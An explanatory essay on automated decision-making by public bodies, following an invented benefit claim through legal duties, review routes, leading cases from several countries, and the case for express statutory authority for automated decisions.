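# Automated decisions by public bodies: legal authority, human review and appeal capacity

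## How public bodies take decisions and where computers enter

Automated decision-making in public administration is the use of computer systems to carry out some or all of the steps in a public body's decision about a particular person, such as whether to pay a benefit, grant a licence or demand money back. Governments have done this for decades in simple ways, such as using software to calculate a payment from a formula in an Act of Parliament, but they now automate much more. In Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, the core work of determining eligibility, calculating payments and detecting fraud passed from officials to automated systems, according to *Universal Credit and Automated Decision Making*. For claimants who pay income tax through their employer, the system adjusts the payment each month using the tax authority's earnings data.

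Many such decisions favour the person and cause no dispute. Disputes concern adverse decisions, in which a public body refuses, reduces, ends or reclaims something, or imposes a burden such as a fine.

### One claim, from application to court

Ruth, an invented claimant, cleans offices part-time and applies for a housing supplement, also invented. Under the Act that governs the supplement, a person qualifies if she earned less than £1,200 in the month before the claim. The Act also says the office may pay the supplement from an earlier date to someone who applied late. Ruth applied three months late, after an operation. Her claim goes through the stages of a British benefit claim, and other countries have much the same stages under other names.

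Ruth starts the process by filling in an online form, which has a box for her employer's name but none for explaining an unusual payment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns in *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, that narrow questions and fields can lead an agency to decide on too little information without noticing.

Then the office gathers the facts, though who does this varies. For Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a British disability benefit, a contracted health professional assesses the applicant and recommends an award to a case manager at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). In Ruth's case, software fetches last month's pay from tax records. The figure is £1,340, which includes £260 of holiday pay left over from the previous year. The tax record shows what she received in the month, but under the Act, only the £1,080 she earned that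 month counts.

An official with the legal power to decide, or a system operating in that official's name, compares £1,340 with £1,200 and refuses the claim. The mistake came earlier, when the software's designers treated "earned" as "received". Miller (2023), writing as Ombudsman of the Australian state of New South Wales in *A New 'Machinery of Government'?*, expects errors in turning law into code to remain the most common source of unlawful conduct when public bodies automate. Nobody has considered whether to backdate the supplement, because a refused claim has no start date.

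The office must now notify Ruth. According to the Ombudsman, a proper statement of reasons covers the findings of fact, the grounds for the decision and the ways to challenge it; a printout of the result is not enough. Ruth's letter has one line, stating that her income exceeds the limit. Without the income figure, she cannot spot the holiday pay. Claimants in Australia have had similar trouble with the software that calculates welfare debts. In *Automated States*, Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023) describe printouts full of acronyms from tools designed for the staff who enter the data.

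If Ruth objects, she must first ask for an internal reconsideration by the benefits office that took the decision. Under the government's guidance, *Challenge and appeal a benefit decision*, she normally has one month to ask. The office then sends a fresh notice with its reasons and evidence, according to *Challenge a benefit decision (mandatory reconsideration)*. Reconsideration can correct mistakes quickly. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to January 2026* (2026) show that 27% of completed PIP reconsiderations, excluding withdrawn ones, changed the award. But the review can also be shallow. Bednarz and Zalnieriute report that hurried review officers in Australia often look for basic errors, such as a claimant wrongly recorded as one of a couple, and miss less obvious ones. An officer who checks Ruth's £1,340 against the same tax record will find that it matches.

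The next stage is merits review, in which an independent body considers the case afresh and can replace the original decision with a better one. According to the Administrative Review Council's *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999), an Australian guide, the reviewer reconsiders the facts, law and policy to reach the "correct and preferable" decision, which means a lawful one and, where several would be lawful, the best of them. In Britain the First-tier Tribunal does this for benefits. Its judges are independent of the government and often sit with experts in medicine or disability. Ruth brings her payslip, the tribunal sees the holiday pay, and she wins. But appeals are slow. Rizzotti and Tomlinson (2026), in *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*, put the average benefit appeal at 35 weeks in early 2026, up from 18 weeks at the start of 2013, and note that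 delay discourages some people from continuing.

If Ruth had lost, she could have appealed to the Upper Tribunal, but only by arguing that the first tribunal got the law wrong. In judicial review, a court similarly examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it made the best choice. People turn to judicial review mainly when they have no right of appeal, or when they object to a whole practice, such as reading "earned" as "received". It is slow and expensive, and a claimant who wins usually gets a new decision from the same office, which may refuse again on better grounds. But it can affect more people than any single appeal. Judicial review and class actions ended Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts from yearly income figures.

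### Rules and discretion

The income limit produces a rule-bound decision, because the law fixes the outcome once the office knows what Ruth earned. The power to backdate is a discretion, a legal power to choose between outcomes after weighing the individual case. The word "may" usually indicates a discretion. Two officials could consider Ruth's operation, reach different decisions on backdating, and both act lawfully.

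Miller argues that legislatures grant discretion because they accept that nobody can write the right answer for every case in advance. An administrator who then fills the gap with a rigid rule breaks the law that granted that discretion. The office would be doing this if it programmed its system to reject every request to backdate by more than four weeks, even if four weeks were a sensible starting point.

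Many provisions fall between fixed rules and open discretion. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal bills, groups several of them with discretion in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making*, including whether a person has made "reasonable efforts" or is "fit and proper" to hold a licence. American unemployment insurance uses many such phrases, including "good cause" and "willful misconduct". Applying them can take long experience. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) describes a Californian claims processor who, when a researcher asked why he kept referring questions to senior colleagues, said he had "only been here 17 years".

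Rule-bound decisions are safer to automate in that the computer does not replace anyone's judgement, but they can still be wrong, as Ruth's refusal was. The Administrative Review Council reasoned that a reviewer has nothing to reconsider where the law dictates the outcome, except in disputes about whether the facts occurred. That exception applies to many benefits decisions.

### Where the computer comes in

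When a public body takes decisions, a computer can help choose which cases to examine, recommend an outcome, or decide the case.

Suppose the office runs a program over everyone who already receives the supplement and flags some for a fraud check, and an official makes every decision after that. The people flagged still have to find documents and answer questions, while others do not. They will rarely be able to contest being flagged, because review bodies tend to treat it as a preliminary step. The Administrative Review Council thought preliminary decisions unsuitable for merits review, reasoning that they seldom have consequences of their own and that reviewing them delays the decisions that do.

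Decision support covers a wide range of arrangements in which a system scores, sorts or recommends while an official formally decides. It includes data-matching when an official takes the resulting figure as given. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses one of the more ambitious versions, planned by Nevada. A Google language model would read the hearing transcript and documents in an unemployment case and draft a ruling, which a human referee would sign or revise. The state hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. The value of an official's formal power depends on how free the official is to depart from the output. Australia and Germany both use statistical tools to sort unemployed people. German caseworkers make the final decision, but Bednarz and Zalnieriute find that Australian caseworkers have little scope to change the category.

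In a fully automated decision, no person considers the individual case. Pasquale, who is generally wary of automation, accepts this for simple, low-stakes matters, such as an online application for a sport fishing licence, so long as the applicant can appeal to a person soon afterwards. The stakes are higher in a decision about Ruth's rent.

### Three kinds of system

Public bodies use three broad kinds of system. They differ in whether the same facts always give the same answer and whether anyone can trace how the answer came about. Both differences matter to anyone who wants to contest a result.

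With fixed-rule software, people write the steps and the computer follows them, so the same version gives the same result for the same facts. An auditor can trace each step. The Ombudsman advises agencies to tag each rule with the section of the Act it comes from and to keep old versions for backdated decisions. The drawback of this consistency is that everyone in Ruth's position with a late holiday payment gets the same refusal.

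To build a statistical scoring tool, developers take records of people whose outcomes they know, find which characteristics went with which outcome, and use the pattern to score new people. Australia's tool for jobseekers uses logistic regression, a standard technique that gives each characteristic a weight, while a Flemish one uses machine learning on very large datasets. Unless someone retrains the model, identical inputs normally give identical scores. Tracing a score to a legal reason is harder, because even weights that are open to inspection reflect past correlations, which are seldom legally recognised grounds for treating a person in a certain way. In the Flemish case, Bednarz and Zalnieriute report, jobseekers born abroad were 2.6 times more likely to be wrongly classed as at high risk of long-term unemployment.

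Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, generate text by predicting what comes next, and they can produce different results from the same facts. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 questions from American appeal cases on which the judges had split and asked three models each one 20 times in identical words, with the randomness setting at zero. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The models dated from 2024 and the questions were deliberately hard, so these rates are weak evidence of how a current model would handle a routine claim. A legal expert also compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them; the answers differed in the weight they gave the arguments. This finding is probably more durable than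 the rates. An official who reads one such answer cannot tell from the text that another run might reach the opposite one.

The explanation a language model gives with its answer is also not a record of how it reached that answer. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) makes this objection to using language models alone for benefit eligibility, and proposes that the model only extract facts from the documents. A separate probabilistic network, laid out to mirror the conditions in the statute, then works out which conditions the applicant meets and how likely each is, so that the applicant can dispute a particular one. A language model could still help Ruth, because it might well notice the words "holiday pay" on her payslip, which the software comparing two numbers could not.

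### Cheap refusals, expensive challenges

Once a system is running, one more refusal costs the office next to nothing, but a challenge takes hours of human work, starting with Ruth's. In written answers, British ministers have estimated what this work costs the state. The UK Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2025) gives an average of £82 per PIP reconsideration in 2024–25. The UK Parliament's *Social Security and Child Support Tribunal* (2022) gives an average of £1,091 per tribunal case in 2021–22, up from £257 in 2013–14, when the tribunal cleared nearly six times as many cases. Both are rough estimates, and the tribunal average includes appeals that never reached a hearing.

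Suppose the holiday-pay error refuses 10,000 people overnight and one in ten of them challenges the refusal through reconsideration and the tribunal. At those prices the challenges cost about £1.2 million, far more than the refusals did, and the other 9,000 people are still wrongly refused. Correcting the code for future claims might take a programmer an afternoon. Finding and repaying everyone already harmed takes far longer, and the Ombudsman tells agencies to plan for that before they switch a system on. Language models complicate the cost comparison, since a tool like Nevada's also makes it cheaper to answer a challenge, but it may leave the person who appeals with no more human attention than before.

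Lawyers and officials disagree about what should protect people in Ruth's position, and they hold four views. The first is that a computer should take a decision only where legislation expressly allows it for that kind of decision, which is already the drafting rule for Australian federal bills. The second is that public bodies can use such tools under their existing powers, as Miller thinks they sometimes can, if ordinary administrative law and good internal rules govern the use. The third, held by Pasquale among others, is that for most decisions a person must consider the case and give the reasons, an idea that Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation partly adopts. The fourth, which *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) supports for high-volume decisions, is that courts and auditors should examine the system as a whole, because one correction to an algorithm affects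 every case it handles.

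## Administrative-law duties that bind automated decisions

Supporters of all four views accept that a public body keeps its legal duties when it automates its work. In *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, Ferrari Zumbini compared national reports from Europe, the United States and China and found broad agreement that general administrative law applies to algorithms, at least in principle. Judges developed most of these duties for officials with paper files, and some are poorly suited to computers.

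### Whether there is a decision at all

A person can normally ask a court or tribunal to review a decision only if a public body has made one. An official who reads a file and signs a refusal has clearly made a decision. The Federal Court of Australia considered a less clear case in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), which concerned a letter that nobody read before it was sent.

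In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told Joseph Pintarich that he owed about A$1.16 million, including some A$335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an official who had the power to grant it but wrongly believed that he needed a superior's approval for so large a sum. After talking to Pintarich, Celantano typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system produced and posted a letter. In it, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a figure it described as including interest. Pintarich's bank lent him money relying on the letter, and he paid on the last day.

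In May 2016 the office cancelled only a very small part of the interest and expected Pintarich to pay the rest. He argued that it had already used its power to cancel in 2014 and could not use it again.

He lost by two judges to one. The majority read the letter as he had, as an offer to settle the whole debt. But they held that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act that makes it final. Celantano had sent the letter without reaching any conclusion about the interest, which he meant to consider later. So the office had made no decision about the interest in 2014, and was free to make one in 2016. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (AUSPUBLAW, 2018) reports that the trial judge had also looked for signs that an authorised officer had deliberated. In October 2018, Australia's High Court refused to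 hear a further appeal (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, thought the mental element was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past" because Australian departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions. He would have asked whether the agency was following its normal practices and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. An official who signs a dictated letter without reading it is bound by it even if it contains a mistake, and Kerr saw no reason to treat a template letter differently.

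The majority's test gives strange results if it is applied literally to a fully automated decision. No person thinks about Ruth's claim, so the office has not refused it and still owes her an answer. That might help her in court, but it might also leave her with nothing to appeal against. If the system had wrongly paid her, the office could later argue that it never decided to. The majority did not go that far. They accepted that their description of a decision might not suit every issue, and they thought that a letter at odds with an official's intentions was "unlikely to arise very often". Kerr is more convincing on this last point, since Celantano himself testified that there were hundreds of such templates.

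The ruling is also narrower than it is often taken to be. The tax office chose not to argue that it had made a flawed decision in 2014, and Pintarich's lawyers raised contract and estoppel (the rule that can hold someone to a promise that another person has relied on) too late for the court to consider them. A legislature can avoid the problem by stating in law that a computer's decision counts as the agency's own, as the Australian statute on business names does.

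### No rigid rule in place of discretion

An official with discretion may follow a policy but must be willing to depart from it when a case calls for it. Software departs from a policy only where its designers have programmed it to, so they must decide in advance which circumstances matter. Ferrari Zumbini describes this as discretion moving from the moment of decision to the design of the system. Germany avoids the problem by banning full automation wherever the official has discretion.

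Officials can make the same mistake without software, as a recent British case shows. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gives recognised victims of trafficking temporary permission to stay while they recover. Its published policy required it to set the length by considering all the evidence in each case. According to Asylum Aid's *Upper Tribunal finds Home Office's secret practice unlawful*, managers had long told caseworkers, only by word of mouth, to grant 12 months. The Upper Tribunal ruled in 2026 that the Home Office had unlawfully treated 12 months as the default. It also found that the secrecy had stopped survivors from making informed arguments about how long they needed. Garden Court Chambers' *Upper Tribunal finds Home Office unlawfully operated secret policy* (2026) gives a similar account. Asylum Aid brought the case and a barrister from the chambers argued it, so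 both accounts come from the winning side.

If the Home Office had instead put "12 months" into a form as a default that caseworkers could change, the legal fault would be the same. An outsider might find it sooner, because a default is recorded in a dated file, whereas the spoken instruction came to light only when litigation forced the Home Office to disclose it. But a default is harder for caseworkers to ignore, and it reaches every new caseworker on their first day. For Ruth's housing supplement, the lawful design would let software gather her dates and medical letter, then pass the backdating decision to someone who can approve it.

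### A fair hearing

Before taking something away from a person, an official must normally explain the case against them and consider the reply. The law varies on how full a hearing must be and whether it must come first. The American test comes from the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*.

George Eldridge received a disability benefit. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him that it thought his disability had ended. He disagreed in writing. The agency stood by its view, the payments stopped, and he could then ask for reconsideration and after that a hearing. Eldridge argued that the hearing should have come before the cut. The Court weighed three factors:

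- the private interest at stake, meaning what the person stands to lose;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong result, together with the likely value of extra safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of providing those safeguards.

The Court ruled against Eldridge, reasoning that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, that medical reports were a fairly reliable basis for a decision, and that anyone who won later would receive back pay, although that could take more than a year. The parties disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Their reversal rates ranged from 3.3% overall to 58.6% when counting only the decisions that people appealed after reconsideration, and the Court thought such bare statistics were rarely a satisfactory measure of fairness.

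Eldridge would have stood to lose the same amount if a computer had cut his benefit, but automation changes the other two factors. The Court said that it judged a procedure by how it works in the general run of cases, not by rare exceptions. This hurt Eldridge, whose complaint was about his own file, but it helps people who can show that a formula is wrong for thousands. A hearing for everyone is still as expensive, but a printout of the inputs and the arithmetic costs almost nothing because the computer already holds them, so a state can hardly cite the administrative burden as a reason to withhold the calculation.

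Through Medicaid, the American public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, Idaho pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. An assessor recorded each person's needs, and a spreadsheet formula turned the answers into a yearly budget. In about 2011 many budgets fell, and the letters announcing the cuts did not explain why. When lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked how the formula worked, the state refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret.

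In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a class action on behalf of about 4,000 people, federal judge Lynn Winmill ruled in 2016 that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. Richard Eppink, the ACLU lawyer who led the case, said in an interview the next year that the state had thrown out two-thirds of its past records before building the formula, because they contained entry errors or made no sense, and that its own tests had found regional differences it could not explain. The court ordered the state to overhaul the formula and test it regularly.

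More of the usual hearings would have done little for these 4,000 people. A hearing officer could have confirmed that the assessor filled in the form correctly and that the spreadsheet added up, and the budget would still have been wrong. A hearing is worth having only if the person can challenge the formula, and few people can do that without a lawyer and a statistician.

### Evidence and reasons

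An official needs some evidence for each important finding and must give reasons that the affected person can test. Until recently, a reviewer could assume that a policy document quoted in a refusal letter existed and that any dispute would be about its meaning.

The Home Office refused asylum to a Moroccan woman who had fled to Britain with her child. She said that she had endured forced child marriage, rape and years of violence, and that her husband, a powerful criminal, would kill her if she returned. According to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited*, the refusal letter cited a July 2021 Country Policy and Information Note for the finding that Morocco protected women in her position well enough. Caseworkers use these public notes to judge whether a country is safe. She appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge also relied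 on the note and dismissed her case, according to Human Trafficking Search's *UK Home Office used “AI-hallucinated” evidence to deny asylum*.

On 14 July 2026 an Upper Tribunal judge concluded that the note appeared never to have existed. It was not in the public records, and the Home Office's own country information team could not confirm it. The department eventually produced a different, unpublished document, which did not describe Morocco as generally safe for such women and recorded continuing concerns, including widespread child marriage. The judge thought the references to the note had the hallmarks of AI-generated text and that, if AI had generated them, this was "an extremely serious failing". He compared relying on the note to relying on bogus evidence. The tribunal is still considering her appeal.

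The judge inferred from the look of the text that AI had been used. Neither account identifies a tool or a caseworker who used one, and the Home Office's spokesperson did not answer the point. The refusal was legally flawed either way, because it would have been just as unsupported if a caseworker had invented the note or misremembered another one.

There is reason to think it could happen again. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, describes two tools that Home Office caseworkers use, both built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One summarises asylum interviews and the other answers questions about country policy. In the Home Office's pilot, 9% of the interview summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, and the evaluators removed them. From April to July 2026, after the department gave the summary tool to all asylum caseworkers, its experts checked 0.3%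 of the summaries. The group is campaigning to have both tools suspended, but its report draws on ministers' answers, freedom-of-information replies and the Home Office's published evaluation.

Claimants are not told when a caseworker has used either tool, so they cannot correct a summary that leaves out the worst thing that happened to them. In a legal opinion that the group commissioned in March 2026, lawyers argue that fairness requires the Home Office to tell claimants and show them the AI-generated material. According to the Electronic Immigration Network (EIN), a British information service on immigration law, the opinion also warns of decisions resting on "material errors of fact". The lawyers were acting for one side, and no court has ruled on their argument.

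Under the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a ruling about false AI-generated citations in court papers, lawyers must confirm that every authority they cite exists, that the judge can find it and that it supports the point. The Home Office seems to have demanded less of itself, but it could cheaply apply the same checks to refusal letters. Ordinary software can check whether a cited note is on the published list, though someone still has to read the note to see whether it supports the refusal.

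### Intelligibility

People can contest a decision only if they understand how the public body reached it. A copy of the rule and the findings is usually enough when an official applies a written rule. If the working version of the rule is computer code, the question is whether the public body must release the code, explain it, or both.

In April 2019 Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled on an algorithm that the education ministry had used to assign newly hired teachers to schools. Some teachers had been sent to distant provinces, or to a type of school they had not asked for, and nobody could tell them why. The court held that the procedure was invalid simply because it was impossible to understand how the algorithm had allocated the posts. It treated the algorithm as an administrative rule written by people and applied by a machine, so the rule had to be knowable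 and a judge had to be able to review it in full. Any weighing of interests had to happen when officials designed the software.

In December 2019 the Italian Council of State added that a person must be able to check an algorithm's output and if necessary reject it, and that the algorithm must not discriminate. It also held that the software supplier's claim to confidentiality could not prevent an explanation. The court treated the design of the system as the human decision, whereas the Australian majority in *Pintarich* looked for a decision in the mind of the official who sent the letter. The Italian approach suits fully automated decisions much better because it leaves no doubt that there is a decision to challenge, and it directs the challenge at the rule the system applies.

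Spain's Supreme Court ruled on 11 September 2025 that Civio, a non-profit that campaigns for open government, has a right to see the source code of BOSCO, a government program that electricity companies use to check who qualifies for a discount on their bills. Civio had asked for the code in 2018 because it believed the program was rejecting people who were entitled to the discount. The government refused on grounds of intellectual property and security, and two lower courts agreed with it. French law has treated the source code of administrative algorithms as a public document since 2016, and French courts do not let officials plead trade secrets when an algorithm affects individual rights, Ferrari Zumbini reports.

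She also doubts that opening everything helps, because it can bury people in technical material they cannot read. Ruth, for example, would gain nothing from the code of the housing supplement system, but she would have spotted the error at once in a sentence such as "we counted £1,340 that you received in March". A charity with a programmer, however, could use the code to find that the system reads the wrong field in the tax record, and then help everyone the office refused for that reason. Dutch courts come close to requiring both kinds of disclosure, since they expect authorities to disclose the data and assumptions behind a decision, including the personal inputs.

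Source code is most informative when the program follows fixed rules, as BOSCO does. The code that runs a large language model shows very little about why the model produced a particular sentence. The instructions officials gave the model, the documents they fed it and the results of tests are more useful. The Home Office has not published the instructions for its interview summaries.

### Vetting that excludes eligible people

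Checks for fraud or income are lawful only if they test for what the legislation makes relevant. Computers make it easy to check every applicant against several databases every month, and each database holds facts collected for another purpose. Ruth's tax record was collected for another purpose, and so were the yearly income figures that Robodebt unlawfully averaged across fortnights.

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020 for working-age adults with almost no income. At the time of the litigation, it paid R370 a month (about US$20), and applicants had to have less than R624 a month to live on. They applied online, and the social security agency then checked their details against government databases and looked at the money entering their bank accounts. A loan or a single gift could push someone over the limit for that month. Applicants who appealed could not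 submit new evidence, so the appeal was largely a second check of the same data.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations. In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria ruled for them. He found it unlawful to accept only online applications, rejected the regulations' broad definitions of "income" and "financial support", and held that the bank and database checks wrongly excluded people who qualified. He also held that people must be able to bring new evidence on appeal. The minister and the agency applied for leave to appeal, which in South African law normally suspends the court's order, so the ruling did not by itself change the checks.

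The ban on new evidence was arguably the worst feature of the scheme. A wrong database entry is an ordinary mistake that an applicant could correct in minutes with a letter from the cousin. With the letter excluded, the appeal body could only find that the computer had read its data correctly, as happened in Ruth's reconsideration.

### Equality

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of Britain's Equality Act 2010, requires a public body to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity in everything it does, including choosing and designing software. Discrimination law usually starts with a person who has been treated worse than someone else, but this duty applies earlier. It requires the body to think and inquire, so a body can breach it even if its policy turns out to treat everyone equally.

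The main authority on software is *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020). South Wales Police used cameras in public places to scan faces and compare them with a watchlist, and Ed Bridges, whose face they had probably scanned twice, sued. The Court of Appeal found that the force had breached the equality duty because it had never tried to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities. There was no clear evidence that it did. The court understood why the manufacturer kept its training data confidential, but held that the force still had to find another way to satisfy itself on this point. An officer looked at every match before anyone acted on it, but this did not satisfy the duty, because people also make mistakes in identifying faces and the duty belonged to the force as a whole.

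*Bridges* matters for benefits and visas because an official reading one application cannot see that a system makes more errors for some groups than for others. Bednarz and Zalnieriute reported that the Flemish tool for jobseekers wrongly flagged one group more than twice as often as another. Finding such a disparity requires testing the system on many cases, with data on race, sex or disability that the office may not hold. The legal opinion on the Home Office's tools suggests that they may fall short of the equality duty. The department could respond by publishing error rates for different groups of claimants, but according to Open Rights Group it has no plans for an independent audit.

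### What the decision record must hold

A reviewer can enforce these duties only with a record of what happened. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes that the record must be true, and that a reader who has only the record and the items it cites must be able to explain the outcome, see what it can and cannot be relied on for, work it out again, and challenge it. If nobody can work the result out again, perhaps because it depended on an official's judgement or on a model that varies from run to run, the record should disclose this and explain why. Brandes writes about contested classifications of any kind, such as the release of an image or the labelling of a dataset, and does not claim that such a record would satisfy any law, but these four uses of a record fit an appeal well.

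American courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds it gave when it acted. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that the agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. This rule matters more now that a language model can write a plausible justification for almost any outcome in seconds. A reader cannot distinguish an honest explanation written months later from an invented one, so the agency has to record its reasons when it makes the decision.

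For a benefit claim like Ruth's, the duties translate into the following contents.

| What the record holds | What a reviewer can test | Ruth's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The legal power, and the official or system that used it | Whether there is a decision, and whether the body had power to make it | Income limit; system acting in an official's name |
| Each fact, with its source and date | Whether the fact is right and legally relevant | £1,340, from tax records, received last month |
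| The version of the rule or model, with its settings or instructions | Whether the same inputs give the same result, and whether the rule matches the Act | A rule that treats pay received as pay earned |
| Any discretion, and what the official weighed | Whether someone considered the individual case | Backdating: nobody considered it |
| Every document or policy relied on, with a copy or a location | Whether it exists and supports the point | None |
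| What the office told the person, and the reply | Whether the hearing was fair | One line; no request for comments |
| The system's output, and any change an official made | Whether a person did more than pass it on | Refusal; no official saw it |
| The latest tests of the system, including error rates by group | Whether the body looked for unequal effects | None on file |

The reviewer can find the mistake in Ruth's case by reading the second and third rows together, without technical skill. Most of this information is easy to record, because the software has the facts, the version and the output in memory when it decides. The use of discretion is harder to record, because someone has to write down what they weighed, and a busy official will be tempted to pick a stock paragraph.

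Compulsory forms do not prevent that. Brandes made 164 defective versions of three invented records, each with one fault, and ran them through a program that checks whether a record has the right fields. The program caught every version with a required field missing and none of the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the route of challenge were all blank. Brandes then examined 25 statements that online platforms had filed under EU law to explain why they restricted content, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. The sample is small, a language model did the first coding, and platforms are not public bodies, but benefits letters can have the same fault.

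These checks cannot detect a false record. A program that looked only for a document type and a date would have approved the refusal letter in the Moroccan woman's case, which had both. Someone independent has to trace some of the references to their source, and an office that expects this has a reason to get them right. Otherwise staff may write the record to suit the reader. In a survey of 100 practitioners that Brandes cites, some described colleagues who adjusted what they recorded and when, or falsified it.

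If the record identifies the rule and its version, the office can find and reopen every claim the rule affected without waiting for anyone to appeal.

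## The case for express statutory authority

These duties govern how a public body uses a computer, but not whether it may let the computer decide. On the first of the four views, a public body may do this only if a legislature has expressly allowed it for the kind of decision in question. Supporters of this view argue, first from the limits of an official's power and then from the scale of automation, that the choice belongs to the legislature.

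### From an official's power to a legislature's choice

A public body has only the powers that the law gives it, and legislation usually gives a power to a particular person, such as a minister, an agency head or an inspector. Because ministers cannot decide every claim themselves, the law also determines who may act for them. British courts have accepted since the *Carltona* case of 1943 that departmental officials may do so, and Australian Acts often list the ranks of staff to whom an agency head may delegate a power. Software has no rank, and nobody can dismiss it or question it before a parliamentary committee. On this reasoning, an office that lets a program refuse a claim has handed its power to something the Act does not mention.

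Austrian law requires an authorised official to approve every written decision, as Zußner explains in *Austria* (2026). Without that approval, the decision is void from the outset.

The usual reply is that an official who uses a calculator has not handed it any power. Austria's Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in 1980. It thought an authority could make a computer's decisions its own by approving the program in advance, so long as the program left its operators no choices. This reasoning works for fixed-rule software, because whoever approves the program can find out what it will do with any set of facts. Nobody can be as sure about a machine-learning system, and Zußner reports that Austrian scholars still disagree about whether advance approval is enough for such a system. The argument from an official's power is therefore strongest for the least predictable systems, while the case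 for express authority over software like the program that refused Ruth rests more on scale.

An official who reads "earned" as "received" refuses the people on one caseload, and someone may eventually notice that a colleague who read the Act correctly gave a similar claimant a different answer. A programmer who makes the same mistake applies it to every claim, so there are no inconsistent answers to reveal it. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support, had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's briefing for members of parliament, *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). A coded rule that was wrong for one participant in a hundred would affect more than 7,700 people. To change the meaning of "earned" openly, a government would have to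 amend the Act or publish a regulation, and opponents could object, whereas a programmer can change it without anyone outside the project team knowing.

On this argument, if code can have the effect of legislation, the legislature should decide where to use it. The decision requires weighing individual attention against speed and lower cost, and the department that saves the money is badly placed to make it alone.

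Legislation also settles whether an automated result is a decision, which *Pintarich* left in doubt. German law goes further and treats some applications as approved when the authority misses a deadline (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, *Germany*, 2026).

### How strictly its supporters hold the view

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, is the best-known supporter of legislation, but it asked for less than the strict view requires. In recommendation 17.1, it urged the federal government to consider legislating for a consistent framework for automation in government services. It also said that wherever an agency automates decisions, people should have a clear way to seek review, the agency's website should explain the process in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. In recommendation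 17.2, it urged the government to consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions. A single general Act could satisfy both recommendations without parliament approving automation for any particular kind of decision.

Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel is stricter. Its March 2026 note tells agencies that they need express legislative authority whenever a system itself makes an administrative decision under legislation. The provision must set out which actions the system may take and nominate a person, by position or title, who is ultimately responsible, usually by treating the computer's decision as that person's own. Agencies should seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before they ask for a provision that covers discretion, and Senate committees will examine whether the system might apply preset criteria inflexibly. The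 Office says the note is guidance for people who prepare bills and not official policy, so it does not settle how a court would rule on an agency that went ahead without a provision.

Its threshold also leaves a large gap, because it excludes systems that recommend a decision, summarise a file or match data. If an official had clicked "confirm" on Ruth's refusal, along with 300 others that day, the office would have needed no special authority. An agency that expects opposition in parliament can therefore avoid the requirement by adding a click. The Austrian government's *Erläuterungen* (2026), its explanatory notes to a bill on automated decisions, contain a better definition. They count a decision as fully automated if the system generates its content and no official checks and confirms that content before it goes out. Entering the data at the start or spot-checking a sample does not make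 the decision human. An official who receives a finished draft counts as the human decider only if they examine it comprehensively and then approve it. This rule is still hard to enforce from outside, but it at least makes the token click unlawful.

### How legislatures have written the permission

Britain has one of the broadest provisions. Under section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, a computer may make any decision that falls to the Secretary of State under the main benefits laws, provided that an official is responsible for operating it. This includes discretionary decisions as well as calculations. The section does not require the department to tell claimants that a computer made the decision, to publish the rules or to test them. It fully meets the demand for express authority but would do almost nothing to protect Ruth, who would have to rely entirely on her ordinary right of appeal.

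Australia has legislated scheme by scheme, and a 2024 count found 46 federal Acts that authorise automated decisions. The usual provision, such as section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, lets the agency head arrange for computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as the agency head's own. This follows the drafting office's model but allows safeguards to differ between Acts, which is why the Royal Commission wanted a consistent framework.

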